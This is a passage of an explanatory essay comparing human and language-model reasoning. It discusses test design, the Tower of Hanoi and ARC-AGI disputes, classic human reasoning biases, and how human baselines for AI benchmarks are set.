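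They distinguish three kinds of auxiliary factor. One is an auxiliary task demand, which is something a test requires beyond the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank compared two ways of checking whether a model can tell that "Every child has studied" is grammatical and "Every child have studied" is not. They either asked the model which sentence was better or compared the probabilities it assigned to the two. Comparing probabilities often gave better results. Answering a question about grammar takes more than a command of grammar, since people can speak a language well without being able to explain its rules.

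A computational bottleneck is a limit on how much processing a model can do before it answers, like having to solve a maths problem without pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf tested the effect of this limit with an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations a chosen number of times. The model had to complete a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars" as the missing word, and after more repetitions on the same sentence it favoured "glow sticks".

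Mechanistic interference occurs when one process inside a network disrupts another. Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained a network to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The network developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier could still interfere on new sums until a later phase of training removed them.

The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe is "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a machine lacks real competence if it does not work the way people do. They use addition to explain why this is wrong. A model that only looks up answers in a table can't add, because it fails on any sum missing from the table, but a model with a general method can, even if no person would use that method. This bias doesn't require overrating people. Someone could know exactly how often people get sums wrong and still dismiss a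 machine because it gets them right in an unfamiliar way.

### Nested sentences

The dispute about nested sentences shows how unequal instructions can affect a result. Many linguists regard the ability to put one phrase inside another of the same kind as central to human language. In *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested models for this ability with sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are ...", where "holds" has to agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". For each verb, they checked whether the model gave the correct form a higher probability than the wrong one. They then added three words to the inner part, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are ...".

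Lakretz and colleagues mainly tested four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 and two of Facebook's RoBERTa, all from 2019. The models made almost no mistakes on the inner verb in the short English sentences, but in the longer ones they did worse than chance on some combinations of singular and plural. GPT-2 did so when a singular noun stood between two plural ones. After "The keys that the man near the cabinets", for example, it would tend to favour "hold" over the correct "holds". Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models' grammar was brittle compared with that of humans, who do better than chance on such verbs.

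The human results came from an earlier experiment in Italian that Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues reported in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). People also made more mistakes on the inner verb when the inner part was longer. However, Andrew Lampinen noticed that the participants had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences.

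Lampinen therefore repeated the test with example sentences before each question, using two versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). According to Lappin's summary in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), with only two examples the smaller model did at least as well as people, and the larger one did better than people on almost every structure. With eight examples, both models improved significantly. Millière and Rathkopf report that the models also handled deeper nesting than the experimenters had tested on people.

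Two examples contain less information than the people had received, and a system that didn't already have English grammar could hardly learn it from them. The examples probably made clear what kind of sentence to expect. But Lampinen changed the model as well as the instructions, and even the smaller Chinchilla has more than four times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, so his results don't prove that GPT-2 had a hidden ability. The improvement between two and eight examples is better evidence that instructions matter, because the models were the same in both cases.

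### Letter-string analogies

A fair comparison is harder to define in a dispute about analogies. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that LLMs could match or beat the average person on several kinds of new analogy problem. One kind uses strings of letters. If ABC changes to ABE, what should MNO change to? The last letter moves two places along the alphabet, from C to E, so the answer is MNQ.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave models similar problems with a shuffled alphabet. Suppose the alphabet begins T, H, Q, M, B, X, R, K. If THQ changes to THB, the last letter has again moved two places, so MBX should change to MBK. The models did worse with shuffled alphabets, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy.

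Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled problems also require counting. A model has to find X in the unfamiliar list and count two places along, and LLMs count unreliably unless they can run a program to do it. People have to keep track of the steps too, but having the list in front of them makes that easy. Millière and Rathkopf think this difference could explain the models' lower scores. If so, counting is an auxiliary task demand.

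Whether that excuses the models depends on what counts as reasoning by analogy. If it means only finding the rule, a model could do that and still miscount. If it also means applying the rule to unfamiliar material, keeping track of the new order is part of the ability, and failing to do so counts against the model. The wrong answers could help show what happened. MBR would suggest that the model had the rule but stopped one place short, while MBZ would suggest that it had gone back to the ordinary alphabet, where Z comes two places after X.

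### The Illusion of Thinking

The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on that puzzle and three others. The researchers chose puzzles because they could make them harder by adding pieces and check every move automatically. In Checker Jumping, the player swaps red and blue counters along a line with one empty space. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

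The models included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, all from early 2025. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size and gave Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. They also tested versions of Claude and DeepSeek that answer without writing out their reasoning first. These versions did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored zero. Just below that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

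The number of moves did not predict how well a model did. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of larger River Crossing puzzles may be scarce on the web, so the training data may have included few of them.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied to Shojaee and colleagues within days, and credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. He pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, yet they had marked the models as failing those puzzles. This was a flaw in the test, but it can't explain why Claude failed with three pairs, because that puzzle has a solution.

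Like Simon Willison, Lawsen also pointed to the limit on the length of answers, which he blamed for the failures at the Tower of Hanoi. He estimated that each move takes about ten tokens. Twelve discs need 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, and 13 need 8,191 moves, or about 82,000, so a limit of 64,000 tokens should let a model solve 12 discs but not 13. But eight discs, where Claude's success collapsed, need only about 2,550 tokens. An earlier draft of the reply had assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step, which would exhaust the limit at about seven discs. Readers objected that models do not do this. Lawsen then argued that models cut the list short because of its length, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

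Occasional slips do not explain the collapse well either. Eight discs take about twice as many moves as seven, so if Claude were equally likely to slip at every move, its success rate should have fallen from just under 80% to about 64% (0.8 × 0.8), but it fell almost to zero.

Lawsen then asked several models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and reported very high accuracy, though he admitted he had run too few trials for a firm conclusion. A simpler explanation than skill at planning is that the program is a standard exercise for programming students, so the models had probably seen it many times. They may be able to write out the recipe but not follow it for 255 moves, which would fit Mirzadeh's finding that giving them the recipe did not help.

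Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation about length more directly with a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position the model had reached. They made ten attempts at each size from three to ten discs, and Gemini still struggled from about eight discs. Two copies of the model working together did even worse, often making legal moves that shifted discs endlessly back and forth. This suggests that long answers were not the whole problem, although the new method may have added another difficulty, because a player who starts in the middle has to work out how far the solution has got before making the next move.

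Gemini did much better on River Crossing once the researchers removed the impossible versions. It could produce a long answer when the steps followed a simple pattern. For example, it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four. These take nearly 200 crossings, but one pair can ferry all the others across in turn. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, which left very few sequences of moves that worked.

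These results don't show whether the models are worse than people, because Shojaee and colleagues compared the models only with one another on the puzzles. They did look at human results on a mathematics competition, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. People scored higher on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, while models scored lower, which suggested that the models might have seen the older questions in training. A human baseline would have been just as useful for the puzzles. To match the models' test, people would have to write out 255 moves with no discs to look at and fail after one illegal move, and some of them should also be given the recipe for solving the puzzle.

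### The critics' case

Critics of LLMs have good reason to be wary of these excuses, because if defenders can always blame a failure on some obstacle, no test could show that a model lacks an ability. For example, when readers corrected the estimate in Lawsen's reply of how many tokens the models needed, he kept his conclusion but changed his explanation from a limit that the models reached to one that they only seemed to predict they would reach. An ability that appears only with the right prompt may also be of little use to someone who doesn't know that prompt.

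Millière and Rathkopf consider a similar objection to mechanistic interference, that a model may simply have a fragile ability if another process often overrides its correct method. They reply that the ability is real if researchers can separate the correct method from the process that disrupts it. This reply works for small networks that do clock arithmetic, because researchers have identified the methods inside them. It gives less support to claims about large models, because researchers usually haven't found the supposed hidden method.

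Critics can also accept that people make many mistakes but object that machines make different ones. People find longer nested sentences harder, but adding three words to some of them took GPT-2 from near-perfect to worse than chance. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but went wrong before the 50th move with twelve. No person would mistake the altered picture of a panda for a gibbon. These differences matter in practice because people know roughly what mistakes to expect from a tired or distracted colleague, and a machine that makes as many mistakes in unexpected places is harder to supervise.

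Even when a machine gives the same answers as people, it may reach them differently. Lappin describes an experiment in which Jang and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to rate how natural sentences sounded. Without a picture, the best model's ratings closely matched people's, with a correlation of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. Showing a picture first pulled the models' ratings towards the middle of the scale but had little effect on people's. Jang and colleagues suggest that people can disregard the picture, while models keep it as part of the context. Lappin also cites Oh and Linzen's argument that LLMs beat people at many language tasks because they have perfect access to a long stretch of earlier text. A high score on nested sentences may therefore reflect better memory more than a better command of grammar.

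Rejecting the models' ability for that reason alone would be mechanistic chauvinism, but a difference in method can be a sign that a model will fail elsewhere. Lappin reports that LLMs are good at judging whether one sentence follows from another when the test resembles their training material, but that their scores drop quickly when it doesn't. How much the difference matters also depends on the purpose. A psychologist who uses a network to study the human mind needs it to work like the mind, while a company that wants translations only needs them to be reliable.

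### Telling a hidden ability from an absent one

Researchers can test whether a model has a hidden ability by removing the suspected obstacle and changing nothing else. If the model then succeeds, the obstacle probably caused the failure. They also have to make sure that any help they give doesn't do the task for the model. One check is to give the same help to a system known to lack the ability, which should still fail. Lampinen's comparison of two examples with eight comes close to this test, although it lacks that check. Lawsen's request for a program does not, because it replaced making the moves with a different task.

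The pattern of mistakes can also help explain why a model fails. A limit of 64,000 tokens should cause trouble at 13 discs, so it is a poor explanation for failure at eight. Testing a model on new material can help distinguish a general method from a memorised one, since a model that has only memorised sums will fail on those it hasn't seen.

When a model's behaviour doesn't show whether a mechanism is missing or suppressed, researchers can look inside the model. Millière and Rathkopf recommend this, but warn that researchers can find what looks like the right mechanism in a part of the network that contributes little to the model's answers. Interfering with the network would give stronger evidence. If the model fails when researchers disable the supposed mechanism, and succeeds when they disable a competing process, it already had the ability.

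Showing that an ability is absent is harder, because there could always be another obstacle. But the case gets stronger each time researchers remove a plausible obstacle and the model still fails at about the same point. This happened with the Tower of Hanoi, where neither supplying the algorithm nor asking for a few moves at a time got models much past eight discs. The most likely explanation is that those models, all from 2025, have a real weakness in following a long procedure exactly. Researchers would need a human baseline to tell whether people have the same weakness.

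## How good is human reasoning when it is tested?

One of the best-known puzzles in the psychology of reasoning uses four cards. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show D, F, 3 and 7. Someone claims that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether this is true?

The answer is D and 7. The D card breaks the rule if it has anything but a 3 on its back, and the 7 breaks it if it has a D on its back. Most people choose D and 3, but the 3 can't break the rule, because other letters may also be paired with a 3. The F can't break it either, because the rule applies only to cards with a D.

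The British psychologist Peter Wason devised this puzzle, the selection task, in 1966. Fewer than 10% of people choose the right cards when the rule is as arbitrary as this one, according to *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026). Training in mathematics helps, but *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which mathematics students and academic mathematicians got the task right less than half the time.

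Wason thought people were looking for cards that would confirm the rule. Later researchers suspected a simpler habit, "matching bias", or picking the cards that the rule mentions. To tell the two explanations apart, they changed the rule to "if a card has a D on one side, it does *not* have a 3 on the other". D and 3 are then the right cards, because a 3 with a D behind it would break the rule. People still tend to choose D and 3, so the same habit now leads them to the right answer.

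People do much better when the rule is familiar. Suppose the cards stand for customers in a bar, the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. Most people see that they need to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. When Richard Griggs and James Cox tried a similar rule on students in Florida in 1982, about three-quarters solved it, while none solved an abstract version. The psychologist Leda Cosmides has proposed that people evolved an ability to catch cheats, but psychologists still disagree about the cause. The bar puzzle shows that people can work out what would break a rule, though they often fail to do so when the rule is about letters and numbers.

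### Believable conclusions and likely stories

People also let their knowledge of the world interfere with logic when they judge syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives this example: all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, since the same argument would also make cats flowers because they need water.

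Accepting such an argument because its conclusion sounds right is an example of belief bias. Lampinen and colleagues report that in a 1983 study by Evans, Barston and Pollard, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. People also sometimes rejected valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, such as "all mammals walk, whales are mammals, therefore whales walk", but this effect was weaker.

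The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% of the students chose the second answer, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

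Critics suspect that many of these people were answering a different question. In everyday English "probable" can mean "plausible", and someone who reads both options may take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. When Klaus Fiedler asked how many out of 100 people like Linda would fit each description, the error rate fell from about 90% to about 20%. Much of the original error, though not all, therefore came from how the question was asked.

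### Explaining one's own choices

People who compare machines with human thought probably get part of their idea of human thought from observing their own, which is less reliable than it seems. In a 1977 article, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but 40% of the shoppers chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. According to the summary in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the processes behind their judgements, so they explain them using general beliefs about how such decisions are made.

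In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 participants pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps, a failure psychologists call choice blindness. The rest of the time they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. One man said he liked the earrings of the woman in the photograph he was handed, although the woman he had picked wore none.

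Most people care little about choosing between two strangers' faces, so these participants may have paid less attention than they would when choosing a house. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* also points out that people may correctly report what information they used in their thinking even if they can't observe how they used it. For example, a chess player can truthfully say that she was worried about her rook without knowing how she came to notice it.

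These experiments suggest how an expert could overrate human reasoning without being vain. If people invent tidy reasons after a decision and mistake them for its cause, human thought will look more orderly to them than it is. A machine whose workings they can inspect would then look worse by comparison. But Nisbett, Wilson and Johansson did not ask anyone to judge a machine, so this explanation still needs to be tested.

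### The defence of human reason

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks that many laboratory puzzles make people look worse at reasoning than they are. He argues that we should judge a way of reasoning by how well it works in the environment where people use it, an idea he calls ecological rationality. His best-known evidence comes from problems like the following.

A disease affects 1% of people. A test detects it in 80% of those who have it, but also gives a positive result to 10% of those who don't. If someone tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease? Many people give an answer close to 80%, which ignores how rare the disease is. This mistake is base-rate neglect. To get the correct answer, divide the probability of having the disease and testing positive by the total probability of testing positive:

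(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.008 ÷ 0.107, or about 7.5%.

The same problem is easier when it is stated in natural frequencies, which are counts of people. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 people who don't have it, 99 also test positive. So only 8 of the 107 people who test positive are ill. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave 60 students 15 problems of this kind in 1995. The students reasoned correctly 16% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with natural frequencies. Gigerenzer attributes the difference to the fact that people have always learned about risks by meeting cases one at a time, whereas percentages are a recent invention.

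Aron Barbey and Steven Sloman have a less flattering explanation. They think natural frequencies help because they make it obvious that the 8 sick people are part of the group of 107. Some of the multiplication is also already done, so part of the improvement comes from an easier problem, and the students still failed more than half the time. *CogBias* (2026) cites evidence that natural frequencies reduce base-rate neglect in LLMs as well, so if the use of percentages excuses people's mistakes, it may also excuse a machine's. Lampinen and colleagues say that base-rate neglect depends heavily on how researchers design the experiment, and that some studies have found the opposite error. They consider the effects of familiar and believable content more consistent.

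The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber defend human reason by arguing that it evolved mainly to let people persuade others and evaluate others' arguments. On this view, people reasoning alone tend to collect support for what they already believe, and do better once somebody disagrees. Results on the selection task fit this prediction well. David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that only 9% of students solved it alone, but 75% of groups of five or six did. If each member has a 9% chance of finding the answer, a group of that size has only about a 40% chance of including at least one solver, so the groups must have done more than copy their best member.

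Mercier also ran a choice blindness experiment with Johansson and Hall. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave their arguments, then evaluated arguments that were presented as other people's, one of which was their own. Of those who did not notice the switch, more than half rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier. It is hard to say whether these people reason well or badly, since they produced the argument carelessly but assessed it carefully.

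Groups don't always reason better than individuals. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) cites studies of number-guessing games in which teams of three or four beat individuals but teams of two did not. Arguing is most useful when someone with the right answer can show that it is right, as in the four-card selection task. Human reasoning therefore has no single level against which to judge AI. A model that beats most individuals at the selection task may still only match a group that has discussed it.

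### Moravec's paradox

People may overrate deliberate reasoning and underrate what they do effortlessly. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this, now known as Moravec's paradox, to evolution, which has had hundreds of millions of years to improve seeing and moving but very little time to improve abstract thought. Logic feels harder than seeing because we are much worse at it. Marvin Minsky similarly thought that people are least aware of what their minds do best.

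An inflated view of human reasoning may lead people to overrate machines as well as underrate them. Someone who regards logic and chess as the highest forms of intelligence may be too impressed when a machine masters them. Rodney Brooks complained that early AI researchers equated intelligence with what highly educated male scientists found challenging, and left out things a four-year-old does easily, such as telling a cup from a chair. Many of those researchers expected to solve the "easy" problems soon after the hard ones. On this account, a high opinion of human reasoning contributed to the overconfident forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s.

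Recent tests still find this pattern in vision. Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on MMMU, a test that combines images with expert knowledge, but *BabyVision* (2026) describes leading models as struggling with basic perception that children develop before they can speak. The 20 models in *KidVis* (2026) fell well short of six- and seven-year-olds on elementary visual tasks. The gap between people and models was wider in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), whose tasks include counting faces and separate regions in an image. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 solved 9 of the 85 problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3. GPT-5.5 solved 2 even when it couldn't see the images.

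Three people are a tiny sample, though all of them scored above 94%. Researchers also design tests like these to look for weaknesses, so the results don't describe machine vision in general. Face recognition is a standard example of an ancient skill that should be hard for machines, but computers now do it routinely. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that the paradox reflects which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and doesn't predict what will be easy or hard for AI. It is safer to treat the paradox as a warning that people can't tell how complicated a task is from how much effort it takes them.

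### Language models on the same puzzles

LLMs learn from text that people write, so they might learn people's mistakes too. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by giving the same reasoning problems to people and to models, including GPT-3.5 and several versions of Google's PaLM 2. They wrote new problems so that the models could not simply remember the answers. People and models both did well on easy inferences, such as completing "If puddles are bigger than seas, then ...". On syllogisms, both tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable.

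In the selection task, everyone had to choose exactly two cards, so a random guess had a one in six chance of being right. Overall, people did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance when the rule was realistic, but not when it was arbitrary. The models were generally more accurate than the people and also did better with realistic rules. Their mistakes differed somewhat, with people more often choosing the two cards named in the rule and models more often choosing the card that the rule doesn't apply to, like the F in Wason's version.

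To explain the similarity, Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the models may have copied human errors, or may have developed the same habit independently because believable statements are usually true and therefore help to predict text. They also criticise researchers who doubted that LLMs were "actually reasoning" because the models relied on simple rules of thumb or did better with common numbers, as people also do. This is a documented case of AI researchers applying a standard that human reasoners don't meet, although those researchers could reply that they were defining reasoning rather than describing people.

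Newer models no longer make some of these errors. Poddar and colleagues gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models and compared accuracy when logic and believability agreed with accuracy when they conflicted. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100% and 99.2%, showing almost no belief bias. A small model, Llama 3.2 3B, scored 82% and 35.2%, but most of that gap of nearly 47 points may be unrelated to belief. Poddar and colleagues classified conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable, so valid nonsense counted as a conflict and invalid nonsense as agreement. Llama 3.2 3B recognised only 16% of valid arguments, and a model that labels almost everything invalid would score badly on the valid nonsense and well on the invalid nonsense even without belief bias.

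Stronger models still make some mistakes on the selection task. Abe and colleagues tested models that anyone can download on 80 arbitrary rules and 80 rules about what people must or must not do. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 100% on the rules about what people must or must not do, but only 70% on the arbitrary ones. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B scored 98.8% and 60%, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored 17.5% and 12.5%. The larger models did far better than the 10% that people typically manage on an arbitrary rule, but the scores are not directly comparable, because half the rules in each set had a negated ending, and people's matching habit picks the right second card for those rules.

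Some success on famous puzzles may also be superficial. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on a problem like Linda's. Jev answered the original version correctly in all 500 trials, but got an edited version with the same logic wrong in all 500. A model that reasoned from the rule that a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts should have passed both. Jev may instead have learned the answer to a well-known question, and people who have taken a psychology course could pass for the same reason.

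Progress in AI seems to remove some human-like errors but not others. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024 on classic questions about beliefs and preferences. Newer and larger models were more rational on the belief questions. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of ten correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten. But the newer and larger models answered the preference questions more like people do. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of six, and Claude 3 Opus to four.

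In one of the preference questions, you receive $1,000 and choose between a certain $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. You then receive $2,000 instead and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both times, the safe option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people choose the safe option in the first case and the gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues suspect that models acquire such preferences when developers train them on people's ratings of their answers, but they did not test this.

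AI models can also repeat experts' mistakes. Blakeley McShane and colleagues studied how researchers use the p-value, which is lower the more surprising the data would be if there were no real effect. Scientists conventionally call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05, and many wrongly treat a result just above that line as showing no effect. Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025) describes how McShane's team told ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude that one group of patients had lived 8.2 months on average and another 7.5. The models nearly always answered that the first group had lived longer when the p-value was 0.049, but did so much less often when it was 0.051. A newer version of ChatGPT, designed to reason step by step, showed the error more strongly. Academics had answered the same questions in much the same way, so their training had not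 protected them from the error.

People still reason better than language models when they have to use context or decide what to find out. Someone who hears "If you're thirsty, there's juice in the fridge" knows that the juice is there whether or not they're thirsty. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' accuracy dropped substantially when "if" sentences required them to work out what a speaker meant, while people's accuracy stayed fairly stable. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), models that reasoned at length did at least as well as 50 people at drawing conclusions from evidence, but worse at choosing which evidence to collect.

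### Do models overrate people?

Economists at HSE University in Russia tested how AI models expect people to reason. In their game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to a fraction of the average, such as half, wins. If you expect the others to average 50, you should pick 25. But if they think the same way and pick 25, you should pick 12 or 13, and so on down to 0. Perfectly logical players who knew that everyone else was perfectly logical would all choose 0. Real people usually stop after a step or two, so a player who chooses 0 against them will probably lose.

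HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* announced that models play "too smart" and lose because they assume people reason more logically than they do. The study's results, which Alekseenko and colleagues published in the *Journal of Economic Behavior and Organization*, are more mixed. They had five models play a number-guessing game 50 times in each of 16 situations and compared the guesses with those of people in earlier experiments. In Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiments, students' guesses averaged 27.05 when the target was half the average and 36.73 when it was two-thirds, so the winning numbers were around 13.5 and 24.5.

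Dividing a model's guess by the fraction gives a rough estimate of the average guess it predicted for its opponents. A lower average means the model predicted more steps of reasoning from people.

| Player | Guess (half) | Average this implies | Guess (two-thirds) | Average this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.00 | 4.0 | 2.80 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.17 | 18.3 | 14.86 | 22.3 |
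| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.72 | 25.4 | 16.22 | 24.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.58 | 39.2 | 22.24 | 33.4 |
| GPT-4o | 20.42 | 40.8 | 22.01 | 33.0 |
| *Students' actual average* | | *27.05* | | *36.73* |

Llama greatly overestimated the students both times. But when the target was half the average, Claude was nearly right and the two GPT models underestimated the students. The GPT models also guessed higher than the audience of a game theory conference, so they did not overrate experienced players either. The researchers had told each model that it had the same skills and intelligence as its opponents, which makes it harder to tell whether its guesses reflected an estimate of people or the role it was given.

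With only two players, the lower number always wins, so a player can't lose by choosing too low a number. Economics students averaged 35.57, and all five models did better by averaging less. Still, none of their explanations included the fact that 0 is never a worse choice than any other number. In the original experiment, only 10% of students and 37% of an audience of specialists in decision-making chose 0.

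The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, but newer ones also have trouble predicting people. On two kinds of task in *BehaviorBench* (2026), even the best predictions missed by an average of 17.7 and 24.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

*Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) found that more participants chose 0 when they played against LLMs than when they played against other people. Most of those who chose 0 against LLMs said they expected the models to reason all the way to 0. This is hard to reconcile with a general tendency to rate human reasoning above a machine's.

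## How do people score on the tests set for AI?

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that test reasoning on unfamiliar problems rather than knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The player must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. In *H-ARC* (2024), LeGris, Vong and colleagues gave the public puzzles to online workers, who averaged 64% on the harder of two sets.

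Both results are human baselines for ARC-AGI-1. The gap between them is probably due to who was tested. The puzzles don't explain it, since the private ones are generally harder. The online workers were adults aged 18 to 77 who earned $10 and had a chance of a $1 bonus, while Chollet describes 97% as within reach of people at the upper end of the intelligence range. A preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% in late 2024, far above the online workers' baseline and clearly below 97%.

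Anyone who sets a human baseline has to decide who takes the test, what they earn, how long they have, which tools and instructions they get, and which statistic to report. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask AI companies that test models for dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology to publish such details, including any differences between the human test and the AI's. The number of attempts also affects the score. Online workers in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), a study of similar puzzles, had three attempts at each grid. Someone with a 50% chance of success on each independent attempt would succeed 75% of the time with two attempts and 87.5% with three.

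### ARC-AGI-2: 60% or 100%?

ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs these tests, released a harder version in March 2025. In *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), 407 members of the public worked on puzzles alone at computers in a conference room, in 90-minute sessions. They received $115 to $150 per session and another $5 for each puzzle they solved. Before starting, they completed a tutorial on the controls. Neither their occupation nor their experience with mathematics, programming or puzzles was clearly related to how well they did.

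*New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* (Johnivan, 2025) reported that the human panel averaged 60%, at a cost of $17 per puzzle. ARC Prize's leaderboard listed people at 100%, but that is the share of puzzles that at least two people solved, not anyone's personal score. The 100% was guaranteed because the researchers discarded every puzzle that fewer than two people had solved. The average participant attempted about 33 of the 1,848 grids under test.

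A group can easily reach 100% by this rule even if its members are far from perfect. If ten people each have a 60% chance of solving any given puzzle, the chance that at least two of them solve it is 99.8%. An AI company would also report a much higher score if it ran its model ten times and needed only two successes.

As people repeated the 100% figure, it became less clear who had achieved it. The Decoder attributed it to a panel of ten experts, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) also credits expert panels, but Chollet and colleagues say that non-experts from the general public solved the puzzles.

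The lower figure, 60%, is also uncertain. It does not appear in the paper by Chollet and colleagues, who report that people succeeded in 62% of all attempts, including attempts at grids that were later dropped. Without the dropped grids, the figure was 66%, or 75% if every puzzle counts equally regardless of how many people attempted it. A blog post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, argues that the paper implies an average of about 53%.

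The averages depend partly on what counts as an attempt. Chollet and colleagues included any puzzle that stayed on the screen for more than five seconds, so someone who glanced at a hard one and moved on would add a failure. A commenter on the same post pointed out that the pay encouraged this, because participants could earn the most by leaving hard puzzles quickly and looking for easier ones. The averages may therefore understate what people could do if they had to persist.

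Whether a model is at "human level" depends on which human score it is compared with. Anthropic reported 68.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Google's Gemini Deep Think reached about 85% around the same time.

| Human figure | What it measures | Claude Opus 4.6 (68.8%) | Gemini Deep Think (about 85%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 53% | Average score, on the blog post's reading | Above | Above |
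| 60% | Average score, as reported at the launch | Above | Above |
| 62% | Successful attempts, including at discarded grids | Above | Above |
| 66% | Successful attempts after selection | Above | Above |
| 75% | Success rate on the average puzzle | Below | Above |
| 100% | Puzzles that at least two people solved | Below | Below |

The figures between 53% and 75% are appropriate for comparing a model with a typical person. The 100% figure shows that every puzzle has a solution people can find, so a model's failure cannot be excused by saying the puzzle was impossible, as it could be with some versions of River Crossing.

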